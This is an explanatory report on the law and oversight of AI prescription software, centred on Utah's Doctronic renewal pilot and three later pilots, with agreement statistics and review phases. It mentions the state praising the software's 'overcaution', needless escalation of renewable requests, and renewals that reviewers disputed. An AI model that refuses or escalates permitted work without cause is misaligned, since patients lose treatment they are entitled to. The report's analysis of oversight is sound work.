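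If a doctor approves every prescription renewal, a company can at least argue that its software only advises a professional. It can no longer argue this once the software sends prescriptions to the pharmacy without a doctor's prior approval. Removing that approval step can therefore change the software's legal status even if its code stays the same.

A doctor's approval would not be enough for some products. Software that chooses an acne treatment by analysing photographs of the patient's face fails the first condition, because the FDA counts any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image. Insulin loops also fail it, because repeated readings from a glucose sensor form a pattern, whereas a single laboratory result does not.

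### Who may prescribe

FDA permission doesn't necessarily allow a device to issue prescriptions. States license the professionals who may prescribe, and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act separately requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law". A pharmacy that dispenses a prescription drug without such a prescription is misbranding it, which can bring civil or criminal penalties. The University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal and ethical?* raises this risk for the Doctronic pilot.

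Gerke, Cohen and Parikh argue that Utah can't solve this problem by waiving its own rules. Gerke told the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's news bureau that the two federal questions are whether the software is a device that needs FDA review and whether an AI tool may prescribe at all. She reads "practitioner licensed by law" as meaning a licensed human, and thinks the pilot may be breaking a law that the FDA has so far not enforced. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also doubts that a practitioner can be nonhuman.

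The first part of this argument is hard to dispute. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's analysis of Utah's later pilots, explains that the state has promised only that it will not itself enforce certain rules against participants. Federal drug and device law still applies.

The meaning of "practitioner" is less settled. Congress left licensing to the states, so a company could argue that anything a state authorises to prescribe is "licensed by law". The argument would be stronger if the state had formally licensed the software. Utah has not done so, but bills in Iowa and Idaho would, according to ABC News.

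A company could also argue that the supervising doctor is the prescriber. That is convincing if the doctor approves each order before it reaches the pharmacy. Otherwise the doctor is authorising a whole class of prescriptions in advance. Doctors already do something similar with standing orders, such as those that let nurses or pharmacists give vaccines. But the person who carries out a standing order normally has a licence too.

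The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, which Representative Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would settle part of the dispute. It would let AI qualify as a practitioner if state law authorises it to prescribe and the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it. The bill was still in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

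The bill's stated purpose is to "clarify" that AI can qualify. Supporters may say this means current law already allows it, while opponents may ask why Congress would need a bill if it did. A bill that has not passed is weak evidence for either reading. Passing it would not automatically legalise Utah's pilots, because Doctronic would still need FDA authorisation and a promise not to enforce state rules may not count as authority to prescribe.

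For now, much depends on whether the FDA acts. Gerke thinks the agency could "look the other way" and let the experiment continue. A hospital that wanted to copy it would be relying on the FDA not to intervene, and that could change under new leadership or after one patient is badly injured.

### Oversight in the European Union

European law regulates even simple prescribing software. In the 2017 *Snitem* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. An interaction alert that is exempt in the United States can therefore need a conformity assessment in Europe.

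The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI. An AI medical device is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation normally requires this assessment for software that provides information for treatment decisions. The AI Act's high-risk duties would therefore apply to most AI that recommends drugs or doses, but a simple alert that only follows rules written by people may fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

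Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Hospitals that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

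The article does not require a doctor to approve each prescription. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so software that changes a dose and then informs a doctor might comply if the doctor can reverse the change in time. Experiments suggest that telling doctors about automation bias does little to prevent it. To meet the article's purpose, a developer would need to show that overseers catch errors in practice.

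The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028. Other high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must comply from 2 December 2027. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties would not apply directly, which would leave oversight mainly to device law.

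*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* finds that American and European rules converge on transparent software, clinicians' discretion and monitoring after deployment. Both also present an obstacle to automatic prescribing. EU medicines law, for example, defines a prescription as one issued by a qualified professional. EU data protection law also restricts decisions by software alone that significantly affect a person, especially when they use health data. A company that wanted to renew prescriptions automatically would probably need a qualified prescriber, as well as either the patient's explicit consent or a specific law allowing it.

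### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI act. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 list the professionals who may prescribe, including doctors and suitably qualified nurses and pharmacists, but not software. A British clinic can use software to prepare a prescription, but one of these professionals must issue it.

Decision support can also be a medical device under British rules. These rules are older than the EU's current regulation and place much of this software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers largely certify their own products. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. NHS England is also revising its safety standards, but the existing ones apply in the meantime.

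### Following, rejecting or never seeing the advice

American patients who sue a clinician generally have to show that the clinician was less careful than a reasonable professional would have been, and that this caused the harm. British negligence law is similar. Clinicians who use software still have a duty of care, but the software changes what a reasonable professional could have known.

Suppose the dosing software wrongly recommends keeping the patient with failing kidneys on 200 mg. The doctor agrees, and the drug builds up to a toxic level. If the patient sues, the doctor can't win simply by pointing to the recommendation. If the new creatinine result was on the same screen, a careful doctor would probably have questioned the dose. If the software had used last week's result without showing its date, the patient would have a stronger claim against the developer, or against the hospital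 if its staff had connected the data incorrectly.

Suppose the software correctly recommends 100 mg, but the doctor keeps the higher dose because the patient has a dangerous infection. If the patient is injured, the hospital's log will contain both the warning and the override. Rejecting correct advice is not negligent if a careful doctor could have made the same choice, and a written reason will help show that. But as more doctors follow such software, courts may be less willing to excuse a doctor who does not. Doctors who fear this may accept advice they doubt, which would make automation bias worse.

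If the software changes the dose by itself, there may be no individual clinician to blame. The patient could sue the hospital for choosing or supervising the software badly, or the software company for negligence or a defective product. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The EU's Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Britain's equivalent law dates from 1987, and it is unclear whether it covers software supplied on its own.

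Under the learned intermediary doctrine in American law, a manufacturer that adequately warns the prescriber about a product's risks does not also have to warn the patient. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* explains that this may still give AI developers a defence when their software only advises a doctor. The doctrine covers failures to warn, so it would not excuse a badly designed algorithm. It is also hard to apply when software prescribes directly to a patient, because no clinician is there to pass on the warning.

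Utah's agreements do not protect companies or their clinicians from these lawsuits, according to Holland & Knight, and they do not change the professional standard of care. A court would still have to decide how to apply that standard, which was written for people, to a fully automated decision.

### Does the doctor carry the blame for software they can't check?

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* notes that some scholars doubt a doctor can serve as an intermediary for software whose reasoning is hidden. A developer can warn doctors to verify every recommendation, and a hospital can require a signature on every order. But if few doctors could repeat the software's calculation, these measures shift blame more than they prevent errors.

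The FDA's fourth condition gives doctors some protection, because software they can't independently check does not qualify for the exemption. Its developer may have to give the agency evidence that it is safe and effective. But doctors still have a duty of care when they use software the FDA has permitted, so they may have to defend a decision that depended on a calculation nobody at the hospital could examine.

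The complaint is stronger when doctors review prescriptions only afterwards. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), each prescription in Utah's acne pilot will carry a clinician's name although no person writes it, and doctors may eventually check as few as a tenth of the prescriptions. A random sample of that size would miss most of the wrong ones. A pharmacist can use the name to see whom to call, but it would be unfair to treat it as proof that the doctor approved the treatment.

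Removing doctors' liability altogether would weaken their incentive to look for errors they can recognise without understanding the algorithm, such as a tenfold overdose or a conflict with an allergy on the first line of the record. It would be fairer to divide liability according to what each party could have prevented. The doctor would be liable for ignoring a visible allergy, the hospital for sending the software another patient's blood test, and the developer for a faulty dose calculation.

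Courts may not divide liability that way, so hospitals should settle as much as they can by contract. A developer that claims its software is safe to use without prior review could agree to cover the cost of the software's errors. Doctors whose names go on prescriptions they will not see could ask for insurance, access to every case and the power to stop the software.

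## Prescribing by AI in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI prescribing under a 2024 law. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the medical licensing board, explains that the law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to waive specific rules for an individual company for a limited time, in return for safeguards and data. Doctronic was the first company to renew prescriptions this way. Legion Health and August AI have since received permission to renew prescriptions, and Nolla Health has received permission to write first prescriptions.

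Doctronic's contract with the state lasts 12 months from signature, and either side can end it earlier for any reason (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* dates the signature to October 2025, while the licensing board gives 6 January 2026, the day of the public announcement. If October is right, the contract expired in October 2026 unless the state extended it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (19 November 2026) still describes the service as open to patients.

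### One renewal, from identity check to pharmacy

Suppose a woman in Utah has a week left of the blood pressure tablets she has taken for years. Before the chatbot discusses her request, Doctronic has to identify itself, tell her she is dealing with generative AI, and explain how it will use her data and where she can complain. She confirms she is in Utah, enters the drug, chooses a pharmacy in the state, uploads her ID and a selfie, and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).

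The software then looks for an earlier prescription in a database that, according to Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz, covers about 95% of pharmacies. If it finds one, it asks her about new side effects, allergies and other drugs, and whether the tablet still works. That last question is hard to answer because high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so her answer is useful only if she has a recent reading. Healthesystems notes that the company's website does not list the clinical factors the software evaluates.

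If the software finds no problems, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to change the dose. It escalates uncertain cases, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that the patient can then have a free video visit with a physician. During the first phase, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that AI generated the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician licensed in Utah.

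### The drug list and the three phases

Counts of the eligible drugs range from 190 to 192. The list covers birth control and drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma, depression and migraine. It excludes controlled drugs, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Doctors and pharmacists who reviewed the list for the state before launch had several riskier drugs removed. But Nonalgorithmic points out that the list still includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and the heart failure drug sacubitril-valsartan, both of which need blood tests for safe use.

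Doctronic's authority grows in three phases. Healthesystems, which read the contract, describes them like this:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Afterwards, for every renewal decision |
| 3 | All later patients | Monthly, for 5% to 10% of cases |

On the ten-level scale, phase 1 is level 5 (the software waits for approval) and phase 2 is close to level 7 (a doctor learns of the renewal afterwards). The scale has no level for phase 3, in which doctors see only a sample.

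Medical Economics, Nonalgorithmic and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describe a much more demanding first phase, with 250 reviews for each drug class. The difference matters for safety because, with 250 reviews in total, most could be for common blood pressure tablets, and the software could start renewing a rarely requested drug on its own after doctors had checked only two or three cases.

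The Utah Department of Commerce's letter to the board requires the pilot to complete the reviews and show "consistent safety" in each phase before the next begins, but it gives no threshold for safety. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in phase 1 about seven months after the announcement. Phase 2 had apparently not been announced by December 2026.

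### Results per 100 requests

In May the state released results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing clinicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and the reviewers considered 69% of those escalations justified. For every 100 requests, that gives:

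| Software's decision | Reviewers agreed | Reviewers disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| Escalate | 19.3 | 8.7 | 28 |
| Total | 84.8 | 15.2 | 100 |

The 91% overstates how reliably the software found the requests that needed a doctor. If reviewers wanted a closer look at every renewal they disagreed with, about 26 of the 100 requests needed a closer look (6.5 + 19.3). The software escalated about 19 of those and missed about a quarter.

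The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, describes the system as "generally showing overcaution, which is good". The May figures support this only weakly, because the software escalated 8.7 requests that it could have renewed but also recommended 6.5 renewals that the reviewers disagreed with.

Those disagreements may have been minor. After about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the disagreements using a published risk scale, and the cases it reported ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

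In phase 1, a doctor can stop every disputed renewal, about 6.5 per 100 requests, before the patient gets the drug. If the software performed equally well in phase 2, about 65 disputed renewals per 1,000 requests would reach pharmacies before a doctor had reviewed them. In phase 3, a 5% to 10% sample would include only about three to seven of every 65 disputed renewals. The state should know what was wrong with the disputed renewals, and whether Doctronic has fixed it, before it lets the pilot advance.

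According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. This is fairly reassuring if most disagreements are matters of judgement, such as whether to supply 30 days or 90. But the agreement rates could be the same even if the doctors disagreed with each other only over harmless details while the software missed dangers they would both notice.

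### The 97% claim and the 2,317 requests

According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Agreement was lower in the state's May results, at 91% on renewals, 69% on escalations and about 85% overall. The company may have used later data or ignored trivial disagreements.

Doctronic may also have counted a disagreement only when both doctors objected. On 22 October KUER published data that Doctronic had reported to the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the software over safety in 13 cases. If those came from just under 600 renewals, they would be about 2%, close to the 3% disagreement that the company's claim implies. This is only a guess, but the definition could matter a lot, because such a count leaves out every case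 in which only one doctor saw a danger.

Doctronic also told regulators before launch that its software had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That figure is little help in judging renewals, because urgent care doctors mostly treat new problems. The main danger in a renewal is that an old prescription no longer suits the patient.

The data KUER published cover 2,317 requests from January to September. The software completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter, compared with a 72% renewal rate in May. The two figures probably have different denominators. If the 72% rate held until September and "completed" means that the software recommended renewal, it reached a decision on at most about 830 requests. The other 1,500 or so would have ended earlier, perhaps because the drug was not on the list, the identity check failed or the patient gave up. A count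 of how many requests ended at each step would show whether this explanation is right and how many patients who needed a renewal left without one.

The service is much smaller than its founders expected. They told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients in Utah could use it in the first year, but it received 2,317 requests in the first nine months, a rate of about 3,100 a year. Low demand may help explain why the pilot stayed in phase 1 for so long. At 250 reviews per class of drug, those requests would be enough for only nine classes, even if every request counted and they were spread evenly.

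Most of the published figures come from the company:

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 99.2% match in 500 urgent care cases | Doctronic's own review before the pilot |
| 91% and 69% agreement | The state's release, based on reviews by Doctronic's physicians |
| 97% agreement and no adverse events | Doctronic's public claim |
| 2,317 requests, fewer than 600 completed | Doctronic's reports to the state, obtained by journalists |
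| No serious incidents in about three months | The state, relying on reports from Doctronic and the public |

The pilot launched without plans for an independent evaluation. Michelle Mello criticised this in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. The state has since begun such an evaluation, using ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. Volunteers have less reason than employees to favour the company.

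### Three options on health records

In its memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three ways to deal with the gaps in Doctronic's dispensing records:

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do | If the patient declines |
|---|---|---|
| A | Retrieve the patient's health record from another provider, or arrange a free telehealth appointment | The software can't renew the drug |
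| B | Recommend sharing the record or booking the free appointment, by the second visit at the latest | The software can still renew the drug, but Doctronic records the reason |
| C | Nothing new | Not applicable |

The office recommended option B, arguing that option A would make renewals harder for people with no regular doctor, who make up 9.7% to 25% of American adults, depending on the survey. The free appointment weakens this objection, because those patients could still take it. Option A would exclude only people who refused the appointment or couldn't manage it. Nobody yet knows how many people that is, and option B would help find out, which is a good reason to use it for a trial period.

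But option B is weakest for the patients whose records matter most. A man who wants to keep taking a drug his doctor stopped last month can decline to share the record showing that it was stopped. The software could then still renew the drug if the old prescription looked active.

### Extra checks for riskier drugs

Members of the state's medicine and pharmacy boards had objected to particular drugs on the list. The same memorandum responded with separate rules for them:

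| Drugs | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove it from the list, along with similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Supply 30 days at first and ask about bleeding, stroke-like symptoms, new painkillers and procedures before every refill; send any "yes" to a physician; require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year |
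| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never let the software renew a short tapering course; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that, with checks on blood sugar, bone density and the adrenal glands |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a basic blood chemistry test within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 to check blood pressure and electrolytes |

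These rules would give the software less authority over some drugs than others. For apixaban, it would mostly keep the patient supplied between appointments, while doctors would still decide whether treatment should continue. Requiring current lab results would also bring back part of option A, because a patient who shared no records would need new blood tests before getting the drug.

The chlorthalidone rule needs clearer wording. If "within 30 days of the first refill" includes the 30 days after it, the software could renew the drug for someone whose potassium was already dangerously low. Requiring the potassium test before the refill would prevent that, although a patient who had run out might need a few days' supply while waiting for the result.

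The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to claim more than $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals in the pilot from the cap.

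It is only partly clear what the state adopted. The State of Utah's undated slides list better requirements for health records, clearer terms on liability, a clearer process for certain drugs and the removal of one drug. HealthDay reports that the state dropped two drugs. Flecainide was probably removed, but neither source names the drugs. The slides don't give the new rules, so Doctronic may have adopted the blood tests and visits in the table, or something weaker.

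The liability terms are also in some doubt. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article published on 31 August and summarised by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues reported that the terms still capped damages, required individual arbitration and denied any doctor–patient relationship. They may have read an older version, or the company may not have made all the changes. Doctronic does carry malpractice insurance.

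### The licensing board's request and the state's answer

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. They argued that refills need a clinician's judgement and complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

The state refused the next day. Officials cited the physician reviews in phase 1 and said that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role is advisory. They invited board members to review data on escalation and on how often doctors agreed with the software. They also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting, which they said sidestepped the purpose of the state's open meetings law.

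The state's answer reasonably addresses the immediate danger, provided the physicians reassess patients and don't just confirm the chatbot's summary. It is less convincing on the board's other complaint. Specialists chosen by the state had reviewed the plan, but the medical licensing board had not seen it. The state seems to have accepted some of this criticism. In its slides, it asks the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals, and Nolla Health met with the board before the state approved its pilot.

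### Legion Health, August AI and Nolla Health

Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. SocialMag's *L'Utah autorise les prescriptions médicales par intelligence artificielle*, a less authoritative source, says that Legion Health's pilot began in April 2026, covers 15 low-risk drugs and costs patients $19 a month.

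The state announced the August AI and Nolla pilots on 5 October, along with one for pelvic floor exercises, which involves no drugs. August AI renews prescriptions for long-term drugs for stable adults. According to Holland & Knight, August AI's software compares each request with dispensing records and looks for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and signs that the patient may be suicidal. Nolla's software analyses a scan of the patient's face, scores the acne and chooses a treatment. Nolla's pilot is the only one of the four that issues first prescriptions.

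| | Doctronic | Legion Health | August AI | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of prescription | Renewals | Renewals | Renewals | First prescriptions and refills |
| Drugs | About 190 for chronic conditions | 15 psychiatric drugs | Long-term drugs that are not controlled | Eight acne creams, gels and similar products |
| Reviewed before issue | First 250, in total or per class | Not reported | First 250 | First 100 |
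| Reviewed afterwards | Next 1,000 | Not reported | Next 1,000 | Next 400, every week |
| Later sample | 5% to 10% a month | Not reported | At least 5% in each drug class | At least 10% a month |
| Condition for advancing | Consistent safety in the previous phase | Not reported | Written approval from regulators | Separate approval from regulators for each step |

The figures for August AI come from Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?*. Sampling within each class of drug is a useful improvement. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 renewals in a month are for antidepressants. A random 5% sample of all renewals would have about a 36% chance of including no antidepressants, while a sample within each class would always include at least one. August AI must also return a case to a clinician if there is a safety concern or the patient has missed required monitoring.

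Nolla's software makes a harder decision than the others because no clinician has already diagnosed the patient. Rosacea, for example, can look like acne, and some acne treatments irritate it. The pilot excludes severe acne and several higher-risk groups, but the software itself scores severity. If it scores a severe case as moderate, it accepts a patient it should have turned away and then chooses the wrong treatment. Physicians can catch this when they review the images in the first 100 cases, but they will catch it much less often once they check only a sample.

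The likely harm is much smaller, however. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that acne creams and gels carry little risk because their most common side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The pilot excludes isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Patients can usually stop using a wrong cream before it does lasting damage, whereas a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. Full automation may therefore be safer to try with Nolla's treatments than with some of Doctronic's renewals, even though diagnosing acne is harder for software than renewing a prescription.

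A hundred cases is still a small test, because an even split across eight drugs would give only 12 or 13 prescriptions for each. That is enough to reveal a frequent mistake but probably not one that affects 2% of patients. But Nolla's reviewers may be more independent than Doctronic's, because the licensing board chose a physician to oversee the reviews. Hindustan Times and SocialMag report that two physicians must approve each of the early prescriptions, while HealthDay mentions one.

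Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, if renewals proved safe. Utah is considering longer-term rules, including licensing AI somewhat like a physician after a monitored "digital residency."

### What the Doctronic pilot can show

Oskowitz has called the software "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. The pilot can't test that claim because it has no control group. Nobody is measuring how often ordinary clinics make mistakes on similar requests, so even a low error rate for the software would not show that it was safer. Comparing Doctronic's patients with everyone else in Utah wouldn't be a reliable test either, because people who choose a $4 chatbot may be healthier than average, or may have no doctor and many untreated problems.

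The company's physicians also have a stake in the result, and may in good faith read an ambiguous case in the software's favour. The ten volunteers would be a better check if they decided each case without seeing the software's answer and had fuller records for some patients.

Harm to patients is harder to count. Doctronic must report adverse outcomes from a renewal, but only those it "becomes aware" of. A woman who goes to hospital with a bleed two months after renewing clopidogrel may never tell Doctronic. Calling patients after 90 days would find some of these cases, and checking hospital records would find more. Without either check, a report of no adverse events may only mean that Doctronic didn't hear of any.

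The benefits are just as uncertain. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the state promised to track whether patients got refills on time and took their drugs, as well as safety, satisfaction and cost. After three months it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. It had received anecdotes about round-the-clock access and help in several languages. Those could be real advantages, but the anecdotes don't show that patients spend fewer days without their drugs.

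When a class of drugs is ready for phase 2, the state could learn more by randomly assigning half of the eligible requests to review by doctors before the prescription is issued and half to review afterwards. It could then use pharmacy records to check whether patients in the second group got their drugs sooner or had fewer gaps in treatment. This trial would need more patients than Doctronic has attracted so far. The software completed at most about 65 renewals a month through September, so 1,000 renewals would take more than 15 months, which is longer than the original agreement lasts.
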